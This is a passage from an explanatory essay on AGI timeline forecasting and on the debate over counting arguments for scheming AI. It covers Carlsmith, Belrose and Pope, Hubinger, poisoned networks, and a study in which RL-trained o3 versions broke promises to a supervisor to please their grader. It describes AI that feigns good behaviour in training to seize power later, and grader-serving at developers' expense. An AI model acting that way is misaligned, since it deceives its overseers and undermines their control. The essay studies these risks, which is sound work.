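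An academic who reviewed the report objected to combining the estimates, because a single probability doesn't show how little evidence supports it. We might give heads a probability of 1/2 because we know a coin is fair, or because we know nothing about it. Davidson replied with an example in which this affects a decision. Four of five equally weighted estimates put AGI far away, and the fifth puts it near. Investing in safety research is worth 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far, while not investing is worth 1 either way. Averaging the estimates makes investing worth only 0.6, which favours not investing. But not investing could turn out worse by 2, and investing by only 1, so someone who wants to minimise their largest possible regret will invest.

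### Forecasting from measured progress

Davidson's numbers are now of historical interest. Davidson deliberately calculated them without considering what AI systems can do, and warned that such a prior is of little use once we can measure progress towards a goal and extrapolate it. Just assuming that there would be no AGI by 2025 reduced the central estimate from 8.0 to 4.6 per cent.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has since begun measuring models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in working time for a skilled human, that it completes half the time. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that leading models' time horizons doubled every four months in METR's original results. METR later added much longer tasks, and some abilities are still improving exponentially. *AI R&D-relevant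 model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that progress at Anthropic, a leading AI company, is about twice as fast as it used to be, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

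That estimate changed some forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows progress. The term means, roughly, AI so good at research that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Previously, even the most bullish of them gave only a 50 per cent chance of this before 2029. This milestone is narrower than Davidson's AGI, so the two forecasts are not directly comparable, but the newer one uses measurements that Davidson's prior excludes by design.

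Strong evidence makes the choice of prior less important. Suppose that some evidence is 100 times as likely if AGI will arrive by 2036 as if it won't. A prior of 4 per cent then rises to 81 per cent, and a prior of 15 per cent rises to 95 per cent. If the evidence is only 10 times as likely, the same priors rise to 29 and 64 per cent, so the choice still matters a great deal.

Extrapolating a trend also requires a choice of scale, but the choice may matter less. Suppose, for illustration, that the best models have a time horizon of 20 hours, that it doubles every four months, and that AGI needs a horizon somewhere between 20 hours and a working year of 2,000 hours. A log-uniform prior over the required horizon gives a median wait of 13 months, while a uniform prior gives 23 months. If the upper limit is instead a forty-year career, the medians are 24 and 44 months. In both cases the medians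 differ by less than two years, compared with more than thirteen years in the earlier compute example.

Lifland and colleagues follow this kind of evidence closely, but they had not expected anything like the acceleration that METR estimated at Anthropic. If METR is right, the part due to AI is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario of very fast progress. The estimate is loose, though, since METR would not be surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times.

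Task length may also be the wrong thing to extrapolate. METR's time horizons come from tasks with checkable answers, and models do less well where success depends on judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America, and the models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. If AGI depends mainly on abilities like these, a forecaster could correctly predict every future doubling of the time horizon and still be wrong about when AGI will arrive.

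## The dispute over counting the possible goals of an AI

Predictions about what an AI will want are harder to check than predictions about when AGI will arrive, because an AI could behave well in training in order to gain power later for goals of its own. In *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith (2023) calls such an AI a schemer. He puts the probability of scheming at about 25 per cent if developers use standard methods to train a model that pursues goals coherently, understands its own situation and is somewhat more capable than a human. He bases much of this estimate on a counting argument, in which one infers that an outcome probably has some property because more of the possible outcomes have it than lack it.

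### The strict and hazy arguments

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) trains a neural network by adjusting the numbers inside it, called parameters, a little at a time in whatever direction improves its score. Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins. A model whose goal is to get gold coins will score well, and so will one whose goal is to get the reward itself, or something that nearly always comes with the coins. These goals are all fairly specific. But a model whose goal is to maximize paperclips over all time could also score well, if it works out that collecting coins now will protect its goal until it can act freely. The same is true of a model whose goal is to maximize staples or happiness.

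Carlsmith's "strict counting argument" is that schemers outnumber the other possible high-scoring models, so SGD will probably select a schemer. Carlsmith explains this argument but gives more weight to another. The strict version assumes that SGD is equally likely to select any of the high-scoring models, but schemers differ from the rest in ways that may affect what SGD selects. SGD may also be able to overcome a very large numerical advantage. If there are 2^100 schemer-like goals for every other goal, and each step of SGD can halve the set of remaining goals, then a hundred extra steps would cancel the schemers' advantage. A large training run may have more than a million steps.

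Carlsmith relies instead on a "hazy counting argument". There seem to be lots of ways for a model to become a schemer and still score well, so without a strong reason to think that training will avoid them, scheming deserves substantial weight. Carlsmith calls this "unprincipled and informal", but it still depends partly on the number of goals. For example, Carlsmith would not take seriously the possibility that a model behaves well because it wants the laboratory's staff to get pay rises, since so few goals lead to that.

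### The overfitting parallel

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning leads to a false conclusion about overfitting. A network overfits when it memorises its training examples and fails on new ones. A network that does well on new examples has to treat them in a fairly specific way, whereas an overfitted network can do almost anything with them. There are therefore more ways to overfit, so by the same reasoning SGD should nearly always produce overfitted networks.

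Belrose and Pope's example is a network that learns to add pairs of numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible answers, and the training set contains 992 of the problems. A function here is a network's complete input-output behaviour, which is a list of 100 million answers. The training set fixes 992 of these answers and leaves the rest open. A function picked at random from those that fit the training set would get about one new problem in 20,000 right. The share of these functions that get more than half of the new problems right is so small that their software rounded it to zero. Calculated with logarithms, it is roughly one in 10^185,000,000. Yet real networks trained on these 992 problems can add numbers they have not seen.

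Belrose and Pope use experiments by Tom Goldstein and colleagues to show that networks can represent the bad functions, which fit the training data but fail on new examples. Goldstein's team "poisoned" networks by rewarding them for doing badly on a separate set of examples. The poisoned networks got nearly all the training examples right but did no better than chance on new ones. Their parameters were also close to those of the networks that SGD normally finds. In one case, SGD reached 98.5 per cent accuracy on new examples after passing near many parameter settings that scored below 53 per cent, where guessing would score 50.

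Belrose and Pope conclude that both counting arguments fail because they rest on the principle of indifference. In a footnote, they cite the cube factory as one of the principle's paradoxes. They add that the principle's successes with dice are no evidence for it, because people design dice to land on each face equally often. If every resting orientation of a die were equally probable, dice would often balance on their corners.

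Someone could still defend the argument about goals with Huemer's rule, which applies indifference only to the facts that explain the others. Suppose an AI has a "goal slot", and a general-purpose planner pursues whatever is in it. Its goal then explains its behaviour, so we could spread probability evenly over goals but not over behaviours, and the parallel with overfitting would fail. Belrose and Pope don't accept Huemer's rule, but they argue that it wouldn't help, because an AI's "goal" is only a convenient description of its behaviour. A real goal slot would be inefficient, since the network would have to store information useful for goals it doesn't have.

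They also doubt that an explicit objective inside an AI would make it a schemer. For example, a hospital system might generate many surgical plans and pick the one that a classifier rates least likely to end in a malpractice suit. If it generated more plans, it would find some that fool the classifier, such as cleaning the operating theatre constantly and never operating, but it would not start blackmailing the hospital's management.

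This is a reasonable doubt about the kind of AI that training will produce, but Carlsmith's 25 per cent estimate is conditional on the model pursuing goals coherently. If such models are unlikely, scheming is less likely overall, but the estimate could stay the same. Carlsmith also replied that explicit goals do explain some behaviour, as when someone books a flight to New York because they want to go there.

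Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming will emerge spontaneously at "perhaps 0.1% or less". Refuting an argument for scheming can't justify such a low figure, because the argument's conclusion may still be true. They do offer some separate evidence, for example that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change gradually with their inputs, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour abruptly when it notices a subtle sign that it could escape. Their estimate has to rest on evidence of this kind, which their essay only sketches.

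### What should an ignorant reasoner do instead?

Carlsmith replied by asking what Belrose and Pope would use instead of counting. Suppose all we know about Bob is that he went to a restaurant in a town with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. It seems odd to be confident that he didn't eat Chinese food. The probability that he did is 91 per cent if we count restaurants and 33 per cent if we count cuisines. Carlsmith doesn't choose between these figures, but thinks the probability should be "hefty".

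Suppose we learn that Bob played golf last week, although the town has 1,000 cinemas and only 100 golf courses. Counting venues would not have predicted this, but we learn little from it about what he eats. Carlsmith argues that we can likewise learn that SGD avoids overfitting without learning which goals it favours. To draw a conclusion about goals from the absence of overfitting, we would have to identify the feature that SGD prefers and show that schemers lack it. Good performance on new examples doesn't rule out schemers, because a schemer can add unfamiliar numbers as well as a model that isn't scheming.

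This seems right about the overfitting parallel, which refutes an even spread of probability over functions but doesn't show whether SGD is more likely to produce schemers or other models. The restaurant analogy is a less convincing defence of counting goals. A town has 1,000 Chinese restaurants because enough people there eat Chinese food, so the number of restaurants is evidence about the residents' tastes, including Bob's. The number of goals we can imagine doesn't give us similar evidence about SGD.

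Carlsmith's other example is a murder in a town of 1,000 people, where a detective might be tempted to suspect everyone equally. Belrose answered that the detective would do better to use what is known about who commits murders. When spreading suspicion evenly does make sense, it is because the detective wants to convict the right individual, which makes individuals the natural units to count. Goals have no such natural units. But a developer who has to decide today how much to spend on detecting schemers still needs some probability, and advice to look for more evidence doesn't provide one.

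### Counting programs instead of functions

The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger raised a different objection, that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. Many programs can compute the same function, and many settings of a network's parameters can produce the same behaviour. Hubinger argued that we should count the programs or the settings, and that this count favours networks that generalise.

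For example, suppose every program is 20 bits long and two kinds fit the training data. One kind encodes a general rule in 5 bits, and its other 15 bits have no effect. The other kind stores the training answers in a 12-bit table, and its remaining 8 bits determine what it does with new inputs. Suppose also that each setting of those 8 bits gives a different function, none of which matches the rule.

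| | Bits needed | Free bits | Programs | Functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General rule | 5 | 15 | 32,768 | 1 |
| Memorised table | 12 | 8 | 256 | 256 |

The ratio is 256 to 1 in favour of memorising if we count functions, but 128 to 1 in favour of the rule if we count programs. As with the cubes, the answer depends on how we describe the possibilities. But if somebody picks the program by tossing a coin 20 times, that procedure makes the count of programs the correct one.

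A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay applied the same idea to schemers. A specification that leaves the goal blank is shorter than one that sets it to "helpfulness", so it has more free bits, and whatever happens to be in those bits becomes the goal. In the toy case, if leaving the goal blank saves 4 bits and the machinery for deception takes 2, the odds are 4 to 1 in favor of schemers. If the machinery takes 6 bits, the odds are 4 to 1 against them. The commenter argued that a powerful AI will be able to plan and deceive anyway, so schemers don't need extra bits for the machinery. They still have to keep track of both the truth and their cover story, which takes extra computation, but the commenter thought this might be very weak evidence against scheming.

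Belrose replied that SGD adjusts the parameters of a network whose size and structure are fixed, rather than searching through programs of different lengths, and that it is an empirical question whether more of the parameter settings produce schemers. Hubinger was happy to count parameter settings but conceded that nobody understands them well enough to do it effectively. Belrose also pointed out that the right count would weight each setting by the distribution developers draw a network's initial values from. That distribution is a fact about how people build networks, like the workings of the vending machine that mixed wine and water, so using it doesn't require the principle of indifference.

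In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimate this kind of weight for a single trained network. They move away from the network in random directions through parameter space and measure how far they can go in each direction before its behaviour changes by more than a small set amount. From these distances they estimate the size of the region in which the network behaves much the same, and the probability that a random draw of initial values would land there. Most of the region lies along a few long directions that are easy to miss, so the method samples flatter directions more often and corrects for the resulting bias.

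For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the estimated probability is one in 10^360,000,000. Differences between networks are more informative than a single figure like this. In an image-recognition task, a poisoned network had a smaller region than a normal one, so a random draw would be more likely to produce the normal network, which generalises. This fits Hubinger's claim that the right count predicts generalisation. Scherlis and Belrose caution that they don't know how close their estimates are to the truth, and they think training probably doesn't simply sample networks in proportion to these probabilities and to how well the networks fit the data.

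They don't connect the results to the dispute over counting schemers, and mention scheming only as something the method might one day help detect. EleutherAI, the research group where both worked, later tried the method on models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. The method was mediocre at distinguishing these from aligned models. On average, the misaligned models changed slightly less when the researchers perturbed their parameters, which suggests slightly larger regions, if anything. This is weak evidence about schemers that might arise by accident, and EleutherAI has no plans to continue this work.

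### Does every reasonable measure agree?

In May 2026 the argument resumed on the forum LessWrong, where a post compared counting arguments to Bertrand's paradox. The author argued that describing an AI by its goals is like projecting the globe onto a flat map. A Mercator map makes Greenland look nearly as big as Africa, and a description of an AI's goals may make friendly goals look rarer or more common than they are. One commenter replied that the choice of measure hardly matters, because almost all of them give little space to minds that value human happiness. The author answered that this was just another counting argument, applied to the measures.

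The cube example shows why that rejoinder has some force. A uniform distribution over the *n*th power of the edge length gives a small cube a probability below 1 per cent when *n* is more than about 6.6. If *n* ranges from 0.01 to 100 and we spread probability evenly over *n*, about 93 per cent of the measures make a small cube this improbable. If we spread it evenly over 1/*n* instead, which covers exactly the same measures, only about 0.14 per cent do. So "nearly every measure" has a definite meaning only once somebody has chosen a measure over the measures.

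The commenter could avoid this by making the better argument that all reasonable measures agree, since nobody would then have to weigh them against each other. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay had made much the same claim, and it is hard to think of a simple measure over goals that gives a large share to the ones humans would like. The LessWrong commenter imagined every possible parameter setting of an enormous network. Some would be superintelligent, and a tiny fraction of those would be friendly. Making friendliness common would require adding very specific information to the measure.

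But training adds very specific information. The post's author pointed out that most DNA sequences capable of producing something as intelligent as a mouse would probably produce something without legs, yet evolution readily produces legs. In the commenter's own illustrative figures, the chance that a superintelligent network is friendly rises from one in 10^9999 for a random network to around 50 per cent after two stages of training, so the estimate depends almost entirely on what training does.

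In a small example of this, researchers trained a video game agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training levels fixed the problem, though countless other strategies would also have fitted the new examples.

Scheming is a harder case. Natural selection can act on whether an animal has legs, but a schemer may behave just like an honest model throughout training, in which case more varied examples give SGD nothing to correct. The outcome then depends on other influences on SGD, such as a bias towards simpler networks or those that waste less computation, and agreement among measures doesn't settle what those influences favour. Such agreement also supports a weaker conclusion than the one in dispute, because a model whose only goal is reward has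 an unfriendly goal but is not a schemer.

### What training selects for

Researchers have begun to study directly what training selects for. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) examined whether models trained by reinforcement learning do what their developers intend or what they believe the grader rewards. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. What developers intend and what the grader rewards are usually the same, so the researchers separated them by training two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both a task that the copies could complete only by breaking a promise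 to a supervisor.

The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training. A late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9 per cent if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. An earlier version broke it 40 and 24 per cent of the time, respectively. Over the same run, the models also increasingly sided with the grader in a set of 14 coding evaluations.

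This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to serve its grader at its developers' expense, but it isn't yet evidence of scheming. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking to include both models that want the grader's approval for its own sake and models that want it as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification or gaining influence later. Their test can't tell these two kinds apart, and only a model that seeks approval to gain power later for its own goals would be a schemer. If the late version of o3 wanted approval for its own sake, the result would count against the strict counting argument, because wanting approval is a single, specific goal and the argument gives it almost no weight.

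Højmark and colleagues expect models to rely more on reward-seeking as reinforcement learning continues, because tracking what the grader prefers scores well in many environments. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the training tasks are diverse enough. These predictions bear on scheming only indirectly. They fit schemers as well as they fit models that pursue reward for its own sake, because a schemer in training also pursues reward in every environment.
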